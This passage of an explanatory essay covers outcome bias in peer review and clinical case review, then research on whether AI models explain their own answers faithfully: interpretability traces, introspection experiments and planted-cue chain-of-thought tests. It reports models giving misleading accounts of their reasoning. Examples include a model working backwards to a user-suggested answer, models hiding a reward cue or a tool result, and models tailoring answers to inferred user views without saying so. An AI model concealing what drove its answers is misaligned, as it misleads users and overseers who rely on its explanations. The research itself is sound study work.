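| Rewards worked | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Rewards backfired | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None shown | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed, interpreted as favouring rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, interpreted as against rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

One reviewer who saw the welcome result found "little to criticize". Another who saw the unwelcome result wrote that there were "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin. An author who received the second review might have read it as criticism of the experiment, when the reviewer had mostly objected to the findings.

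The reviewers who complained about the eight children had found a real error, and it was a good reason to criticize the paper. But most of the reviewers who liked the result missed the error or let it pass. Those who disliked the result caught it far more often, probably because they disliked the result. Checking whether an objection is correct therefore won't show whether it led the reviewer to reject the paper.

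Each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers, and the difference in the methods ratings was barely statistically significant. Reviewers also did not always search harder for errors when they disliked a paper. Those who read the mixed results with an unfavourable discussion gave the paper a lower recommendation than those who read that rewards had backfired, but far fewer of them noticed the error.

Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues (2010) ran a larger version with two orthopaedic journals, and this time they planted the errors. They sent 238 reviewers a fabricated clinical trial in which the treatment either worked or made no difference, and 210 replied. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other. Reviewers rated the identical methods section 8.24 when the result was positive and 7.53 when it was not. They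 missed most of the errors in both versions, but found about twice as many when the treatment made no difference, an average of 0.85 compared with 0.41 in the positive version.

It can be sensible for reviewers to scrutinize a surprising result more closely. Someone who has seen rewards work in dozens of studies has some reason to suspect a mistake in one that finds the opposite. But then the honest objection is that the result is hard to believe. That doesn't justify rating the methods lower, since they are the same in both versions.

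Reviewer bias may also have less effect on what journals publish than these experiments suggest. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* tracked real journal submissions and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative results. After adjustment for quality, positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication, but the confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so a large advantage is still possible. Authors may also hold back weak negative studies, so the ones they submit could be better in ways that nobody measured.

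### Judging the method first

Mahoney suggested that journals could ask reviewers to judge a study's question and methods without seeing its results, but he warned that reviewers might still disagree with one another. His own reviewers had predicted, on average, that their ratings of the methods would have a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The actual figure was 0.03. The reviewers seem to have wrongly thought that they were applying a shared standard.

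Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had people with and without children read about two studies that compared day care with care at home and reached opposite conclusions. One study assigned children to the two kinds of care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Participants normally found fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. But among those who had to say which method was more valid before learning what each study had found, prior beliefs no longer predicted how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more readily.

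A later analysis of the same data suggests why people had judged the methods unfairly. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, so they presumably hoped to be wrong. Their ratings followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. A reviewer can apparently reason backwards because she thinks she already knows the answer, even if she doesn't want any particular one. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) found that hiding information from evaluators also reduces bias in political disagreements.

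### Hypotheses written after the results

Authors have more freedom than reviewers, because they choose which results to report and what to say they were looking for. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named one use of this freedom "HARKing", for hypothesizing after the results are known. An author who HARKs finds a pattern in the data, makes up a hypothesis that would have predicted it, and presents the hypothesis as if it had come first. The paper's introduction is then a rationalized explanation of why the researchers ran the study.

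It matters when the hypothesis appeared because chance produces patterns too. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing one so strong when the treatment does nothing. Suppose they test a useless drug on k independent outcomes, such as sleep, appetite and mood. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

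which is 5% for one outcome, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. If the drug seems to improve sleep and the authors write that they had always expected this, a reader will take the result for a successful prediction. She cannot see the other 19 outcomes.

The obvious remedy is a dated public record of the plan, which anyone can compare with the finished paper. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol the first patient, and to name the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Psychologists and others have adopted a similar practice, preregistration, posting their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data.

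Registration may have changed trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when the American public registry opened, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of 25 published later, two did. Registration may have made it harder for researchers to swap one outcome for another. But standard care also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

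### Comparing the plan with the paper

Researchers who register one outcome and report another are outcome switching, which can be caught only if someone compares the two. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford began doing this in the COMPare project. For every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, they searched the paper for each outcome listed in the original protocol or registry entry.

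Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that Goldacre and colleagues thought needed correcting. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Some editors replied that the method was too mechanical, because registry entries can be sketchy and researchers sometimes change a plan for good reasons. This is a fair objection to treating every change as misconduct, but a weaker defence of failing to mention the change, which would have taken only a sentence in the paper.

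COMPare counted discrepancies and did not try to establish motives, but other research suggests that the choice of outcomes isn't random. In a 2008 review, Kerry Dwan and colleagues found that the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for others. In the studies they reviewed, 40% to 62% of trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

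Peer reviewers could catch these changes, but they usually don't compare the paper with the registry. In one test, early-career researchers using an online checklist found 84% of the faults in how trials were reported, including switched primary outcomes, while the journals' usual reviewers had found 19%. The checklist users also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. An editor can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by looking at the registry, so the checklist seems worth using.

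### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

A registered report goes further than preregistration. The authors send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers criticize the plan, and if the editor accepts it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors carry out the plan properly. Because reviewers judge the plan before there are results, they can't object to the results at that stage, and authors have less to gain from making the results look better.

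Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap could arise because many registered reports repeat studies whose findings were already in doubt, but the figure was still only 50% among those that tested something new. Researchers may also choose this format for their riskier ideas. Even so, it is hard to believe that psychologists who publish in the usual way predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

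Preregistration has worked less well without the journal's promise. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies with preregistration badges in *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned the sample size, which participants to exclude, and the statistical analysis, all choices that give a researcher room to get a better result.

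A larger comparison by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2023) had similar results. It matched 459 preregistrations with the papers that followed and found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed a hypothesis's direction. However, the added and changed hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be statistically significant, so many of these departures may have been careless rather than self-serving. In a study of psychology papers, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) found that preregistered studies reported positive results about as often as others.

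A public plan probably does little if nobody reads it. Reviewers of a registered report have already argued over the plan and usually see the finished paper too, but a busy reader of a preregistered study may notice the preregistration badge and assume that somebody has checked. The plan can also be too vague to constrain the author. For example, "We expect exercise to improve wellbeing" allows an author to report whichever of six questionnaires gave the best result. A registry records when the researchers posted the plan, but not whether they had already looked at the data.

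### Case reviews that begin with the outcome

When a patient dies unexpectedly, a hospital often asks other doctors to judge whether the care was reasonable. They know how the case ended, but the treating doctor did not know this when she made her decisions. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) gave anaesthesiologists pairs of cases in which the care was identical but the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. The reviewers were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

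General practitioners who train younger doctors do the same. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors in the Netherlands scored trainees' decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the final sentence of each case varied, giving either a good or a bad outcome for the patient. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or below meant insufficient. Supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad outcome. Yet most of their comments, positive or negative, were about how the trainee had reached the decision, not the patient's outcome. A trainee criticized after a bad outcome would therefore think she had reasoned badly, though the same decision might have passed if the patient had recovered.

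The bias may be weaker when the care is clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases and gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of them. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people reason backwards when the standard is loose enough to allow it.

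An outcome is sometimes evidence about the care. If a surgeon's notes describe a routine operation and the patient turns out to have a cut bile duct, the reviewer has learned something the notes left out. This can't explain the experiments' results, because the reviewers had the same description of the care in both versions. But it does mean that a hospital shouldn't permanently conceal every outcome from reviewers.

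The hospital could instead show the reviewer the file up to the moment of the decision, have her write down her judgment, and only then reveal what happened. She may revise her judgment, but the first one stays on record. The FBI's fingerprint examiners work in a similar way because in 2004 they wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general found that they had reasoned backwards, from details in Mayfield's prints to faint marks in the print from Madrid. The FBI now requires examiners to record the features of the print from the scene before they look at a suspect's.

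Hospitals have more trouble hiding the outcome from reviewers, who can guess it because reviews usually take place because something went wrong. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* recommends also discussing cases that went well and asking whether the surgeons were right for the right reasons. If a hospital mixed these cases in with the others, the reviewer could no longer assume that the patient had come to harm. But someone still has to prepare the file, and a person who knows that the patient died of a blood clot will tend to include the sore calf and leave out the many complaints that turned out not to matter.

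### When something unforeseen matters

Fixed criteria work badly when nobody expected the most important fact. Pfizer tested sildenafil for angina in the early 1990s. It did little for the heart, but men in the trials reported erections. If the researchers had ignored everything except the planned outcome, they would have missed the effect that led to Viagra. Unexpected harms matter even more, so researchers who register blood pressure as a trial's main outcome must still report liver damage.

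Registration allows for unplanned findings as long as authors say which findings they planned and which they didn't. An unplanned finding is then a hypothesis for the next study to test. Auditors follow much the same rule when they mark a document as a late addition to a file. But journals and readers give more credit for a confirmed prediction than for an interesting unplanned finding, so authors have a motive not to disclose that a finding was unplanned.

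People can also choose criteria to suit a result they already want. An employer with a favourite in mind can advertise for that person's exact qualifications, such as six years' experience and fluent Portuguese. He sets the criteria before anyone applies and applies them consistently, so comparing how he treated the applicants wouldn't reveal the favouritism. Committing in advance helps only if the person who sets the criteria doesn't know whom the criteria will favour. The same condition applies to a marking scheme for an AI model that grades other models' answers.

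Criteria chosen in good faith can still be wrong. Suppose a firm requires five years' experience and then receives an application from someone with two years who has already run a finance department. If the manager can't make an exception, the firm loses a good accountant. If he can make exceptions freely, he can again choose reasons that suit the people he likes. The firm could let him make an exception if he writes down why before the interview. After a few years, it could check these records to see whether applicants with the same two years' experience but a different accent had ever received one.

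## Can an AI system report how it reached its answer?

A chat assistant explains its answers the same way it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the conversation so far, then picks one and repeats. After a question like "How did you get that?", the most likely tokens are those that begin a plausible explanation, because plausible explanations usually followed such questions in the text the model learned from.

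A model's explanation of its answer may be true, because some trace of how it reached the answer may be available when it writes the explanation. While processing each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and later steps can draw on the activations from earlier ones. But nothing in ordinary training makes the model use that trace. Developers can reward a correct answer or an explanation that users like, but to reward a true explanation, they would have to know how the model reached the answer, and they usually don't.

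### What would count as access

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a modest definition of introspection. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. A lucky guess doesn't qualify, and neither does a correct statement that the model picked up from its training data.

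Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work. They then asked Gemini to estimate its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among the likely tokens. Users choose the setting outside the conversation, so the model can't have learned it in training. At a low setting, Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text on which Gemini based its estimate.

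But anyone reading the same text could have made the same estimate. Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning the model must do better than an outsider could with similar effort. Nisbett and Wilson set much the same test for people in 1977. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the report must come from a part of the model that represents the model's own processing. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high. The rule could be reliable without representing the model's processing.

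That last condition matters for theories of mind, but the causal link is the important part for checking explanations. Singh and colleagues' simple rule could therefore be useful to an auditor as long as it stayed reliable.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

To compare a self-explanation with the computation behind it, researchers need some way to see the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, developed one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A model's basic units each take part in many unrelated tasks, so watching them directly reveals little. The researchers went about it indirectly:

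1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. For a particular prompt, they worked out which features were active and how strongly each one contributed to the others and to the answer.
3. They returned to the original model, suppressed or swapped some of those features, and checked whether its answer changed as expected.

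For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the features for Texas seemed to be an intermediate step. Replacing them with the features for California changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

The researchers then asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Two calculations had run in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a kind of memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens.

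This explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no sign of carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate. It also justifies the answer better than the real method would. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add through training that shaped its network until it got sums right, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

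A chain of thought can go wrong too, even though it comes before the answer. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's working changed to arrive at that one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and got it right whatever the user suggested. A reader who saw only the written working would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

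These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. It also could not show why the model used the suggested answer. Like the split-brain cases, these examples show that a fluent explanation can be false, but not how often that happens. To estimate the rate, researchers need tests they can run quickly on thousands of answers, such as planting cues.

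### Models with hidden preferences

The best-known evidence that models can describe their own decisions comes from a study that uses judgment analysis. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. One of them, Macbeth, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each chooser a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

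They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 of each chooser's decisions. The training examples showed which option the chooser picked but never the weights. After training, the models made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations contained no choices, so the models could not infer the answer from their earlier ones.

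The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the real ones:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained only to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences that nobody had trained, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences that nobody had trained, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

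Common sense can't explain the improvement, because the top row shows that the original models, which had plenty of it, still guessed badly. To give the models practice at reporting, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the choosers. They then tested the models on the other half, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The last two rows cover 100 new choosers, for whom the models had to rely on their existing assumptions. Practice helped there too, which suggests the models had learned something more general than reciting the weights from one experiment.

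Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to make the choices Macbeth would make may also have taught it, as a sort of fact, that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then report that fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices. The reports also concern general preferences rather than a particular decision. A borrower who wants to know why a model refused her loan needs more than an accurate account of how it usually treats borrowers.

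### The same experiment on newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals anyone can inspect. They distinguish a faithful report, which matches the model's real weights, from a grounded one, which also arises from the process it describes. If a model had memorized a true fact about Macbeth, its report might be faithful without being grounded.

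All five sizes of Qwen3 learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion adjustable parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. By the end, two of the smaller models gave reports that tended to run opposite to their real weights, and the researchers can't fully explain why. Even in the largest model, accurate reporting came late. In one version, a third of the way to the final checkpoint, its choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. By the final checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report anything. A model can therefore make a decision well while its description of that decision is almost useless. When Atkinson and colleagues tried Google's Gemma 4, again only the large version reported accurately, but without the delay.

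The researchers' explanation depends on where the model stores its preferences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and as training went on, the preferences moved five or six layers earlier. The parts of the model that put things into words may be able to use only information that reaches them early enough. To test this, the researchers trained a medium-sized model whose reports had been inaccurate, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

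They also looked for a sign of grounding that does not require reading the report. For 32 matched pairs of models, one faithful and one not, they measured how much each part of a small trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the others. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the faithful models than in the others, which is evidence that the faithful models' choices and reports share a cause.

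This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report can come from the same source as its decision. But the groups' scores overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model, just as jury statistics can't settle an individual case. Among 100 choosers within a single model, the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.20). The decisions were also far more clear-cut than a decision about a loan or a diagnosis, because they depended on five numbers and a simple formula.

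### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Researchers can also test for introspective access by asking a model to predict its own behaviour. In a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this counts as self-knowledge. However, the model may have computed its answer internally and then described the result, which would let it report what it would do but not why.

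Models do not always report on themselves more accurately than outsiders do. Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. They found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The overall evidence is mixed, according to the survey.

Some apparent successes also have simpler explanations. In one type of experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, then asked the model to predict each sentence's group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the sentences did at least as well as the model. When they made the groups independent of what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common group.

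Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as the sea, to Claude's activations. Claude sometimes reported that something had changed, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues repeated this with other models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as tampering with their activations. Both models still confused the two kinds of trial when they could choose "the prompt" as an answer. They seem to have detected something odd without being able to tell what it was.

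Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests can't establish that models have self-knowledge, not that models lack it. Training may help. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes an attempt to train models out of giving reports that bypass the state they describe, but it leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

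### Translating activations into words

Instead of asking the model, researchers can train another one to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two adapted copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in English. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the two together and score them by

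1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These readouts can reveal what the model leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed the number came from the tool. The readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. Tracing the features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with the sum, supported this account.

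But the readouts also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one readout named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for general themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Claims about what the model was doing with a passage are much harder to check than claims about the passage itself, which a reader can compare with the text.

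Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the scoring is the problem. They imagine a readout in which an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is described as deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the mention of "sorry" to rebuild the activation, so the part about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without much effect on the score.

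This seems right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had other evidence. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

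Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection. They object that the altered state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions, or just a tendency to produce certain outputs. An auditor who only wants to know whether the reward mattered can ignore the difference and use a simpler test, which is to remove the line about the reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. The difference matters more to someone who suspects a model of concealing its aims. There may then be no line to remove and no independent way to check the readout, although people most want such a tool for cases like this.

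### How far the comparison with people goes

The model described a plausible method of addition instead of the one it used, much as Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict. Their outsider test and judgment analysis also work on models with little change, because both need only decisions and reports of how they were made.

Other parallels are mostly just shared vocabulary. People who confabulate are sincere, and nobody has shown what sincerity would mean for a language model. Researchers who say that a model confabulates usually mean only that it produced something fluent and false. "Introspection" also covers different tasks. Morris and colleagues' participants looked back on 100 choices they had just made. Plunkett and colleagues' models had no choices to look back on, so their task was more like describing one's general taste in homes. A separate network writes the readout of a model's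 activations, so the readout is not a self-report and is closer to a radiologist's interpretation of a scan.

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models did about as well as people, whose best correlation was roughly 0.80. But the models reached 0.75 only after training on the correct answers, and the people had no such training.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher with access to a model can return it to the moment before it answered, change one detail and run it again. A person can read the job applicant's file for the first time only once, so the same reader can't be tested both with and without the coffee spill.

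## Do comparison and repeated questioning expose false AI explanations?

A tester can give a language model the same input with one line changed, an exact comparison that courts lack. If the answer changes, the model's explanation should account for the change. Almost anyone who can use the model can try this without access to its internals.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to test seven models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as too serious a concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Neither explanation cited religion, and either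 would have looked sensible alone.

To find such cases, the researchers had a language model read 30 files and suggest details that might matter. For each detail, they made two versions of many files, one emphasizing the detail and one removing it, and looked for pairs in which the decision flipped. If the detail is irrelevant, about as many flips should go one way as the other. They reported a hidden influence when significantly more flips went one way and the reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of flipped pairs. Across 2,500 loan applications, belonging to a minority religion raised Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of flipped pairs. In the hiring task, several models slightly favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points.

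Researchers audit human employers by sending out matching CVs under different names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adapts this design to mortgages, using 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, credit score and other financial details but names associated with different races.

A flip in a single pair is weak evidence, because a model may decide the same file differently on two runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing a comma can change an answer, and that a model may react to an edited text because the edit sounds unnatural. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of a file only once, so their figures show that religion mattered across the applications, but not which flips it caused. A tester can find out, as a court cannot, by running each version of one file 100 times. If the model approves the loan 20 times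 without the sentence about religion and 90 times with it, the sentence made a difference to that applicant. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the punctuation, to see how much the decisions vary anyway.

Comparison can also show whether an explanation gives each factor the right importance. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much changing each piece of information shifts a model's answers, and how often the model's explanations imply that the information mattered. It then correlates the two measures, much as judgment analysis does with doctors.

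### Planting a cue

Most details in a real file have small effects, so researchers often plant a cue that is likely to sway the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues did this. They gave two early chat models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and arranged the examples' options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

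In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave the models six kinds of cue, such as a supposed answer key in the question's metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and record its answer.
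2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the option the cue suggested.
4. Check how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue.

Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 questions and also runs each question a second time without the cue, to see how often the answer moves by chance. These counts are invented:

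| What the tester counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 |
| Answers that moved to the suggested option with the cue | 300 |
| Answers that moved to the same option without the cue | 30 |
| Explanations that mention the cue, among the 300 | 120 |

Of the 300 explanations, 120 mention the cue, a simple rate of 40%. But about 30 of the 300 answers would probably have moved anyway, so the cue changed only about 270. If none of the explanations for those 30 chance moves mentions the cue, the true rate is 120/270, or 44%. If all 30 mention it, the rate is 90/270, or 33%. The tester can't tell which answers moved by chance, so the counts alone can only place the true rate between roughly 33% and 44%.

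In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and cues modelled on Chen's. The models moved to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The rate also varied with the type of cue. It was 79.4% when the cue was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it said that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

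DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged the explanations differently. The difference in judging is a serious problem for the test. Young's main results come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each explanation depended on the cue. A second method accepted any explanation that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the doubtful cases to a panel of models. The second method found that models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time, more than any other cue. Sonnet's judgments made the professor the second least acknowledged of the five written cues. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young argues that a faithfulness rate is therefore not an objective property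 of a model. A buyer shown such a percentage should ask what the judge counted as an acknowledgement.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer is usually a short argument for one option, and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Still, someone who reads only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

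### Cues that arrive by email

In the tests so far, the cue was part of the question. An assistant that can search someone's email may instead pick up a cue from the search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and included a cue that the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of an email search. They either stated the user's views outright or left the model to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

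When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a message, and also when they had to infer the user's views. The difference between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring for seven models but widened it for four.

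Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. If models responded less to cues from tools, a larger share of the matches would be coincidental, so fewer chains of thought would mention tailoring. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Models that are easier to sway with a cue don't necessarily omit it from their reasoning more often. According to the blog post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Gemini 3 Flash followed a simple cue more often than any other model tested, but its rate of omitting the cue was about average. GPT-5.5 omitted the cue most often, although it was only moderately easy to sway.

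### What silence about a cue shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a cue and still describe reasoning the model used. They argue that many explanations that fail the planted-cue test are incomplete, not unfaithful, because a few paragraphs cannot list everything that affects a large computation. They studied three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose explanations failed the test at least 80% of the time.

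When they replaced a failed explanation with three dots, the model often gave a different answer, so the answer had depended on the explanation. They also found that the cue had influenced the answer partly by changing the reasoning in the explanation. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that a cue often tilts the reasoning along the way, and that models may leave the cue out because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer.

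Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations from Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the cue was an answer key in the metadata or a black square beside an option.

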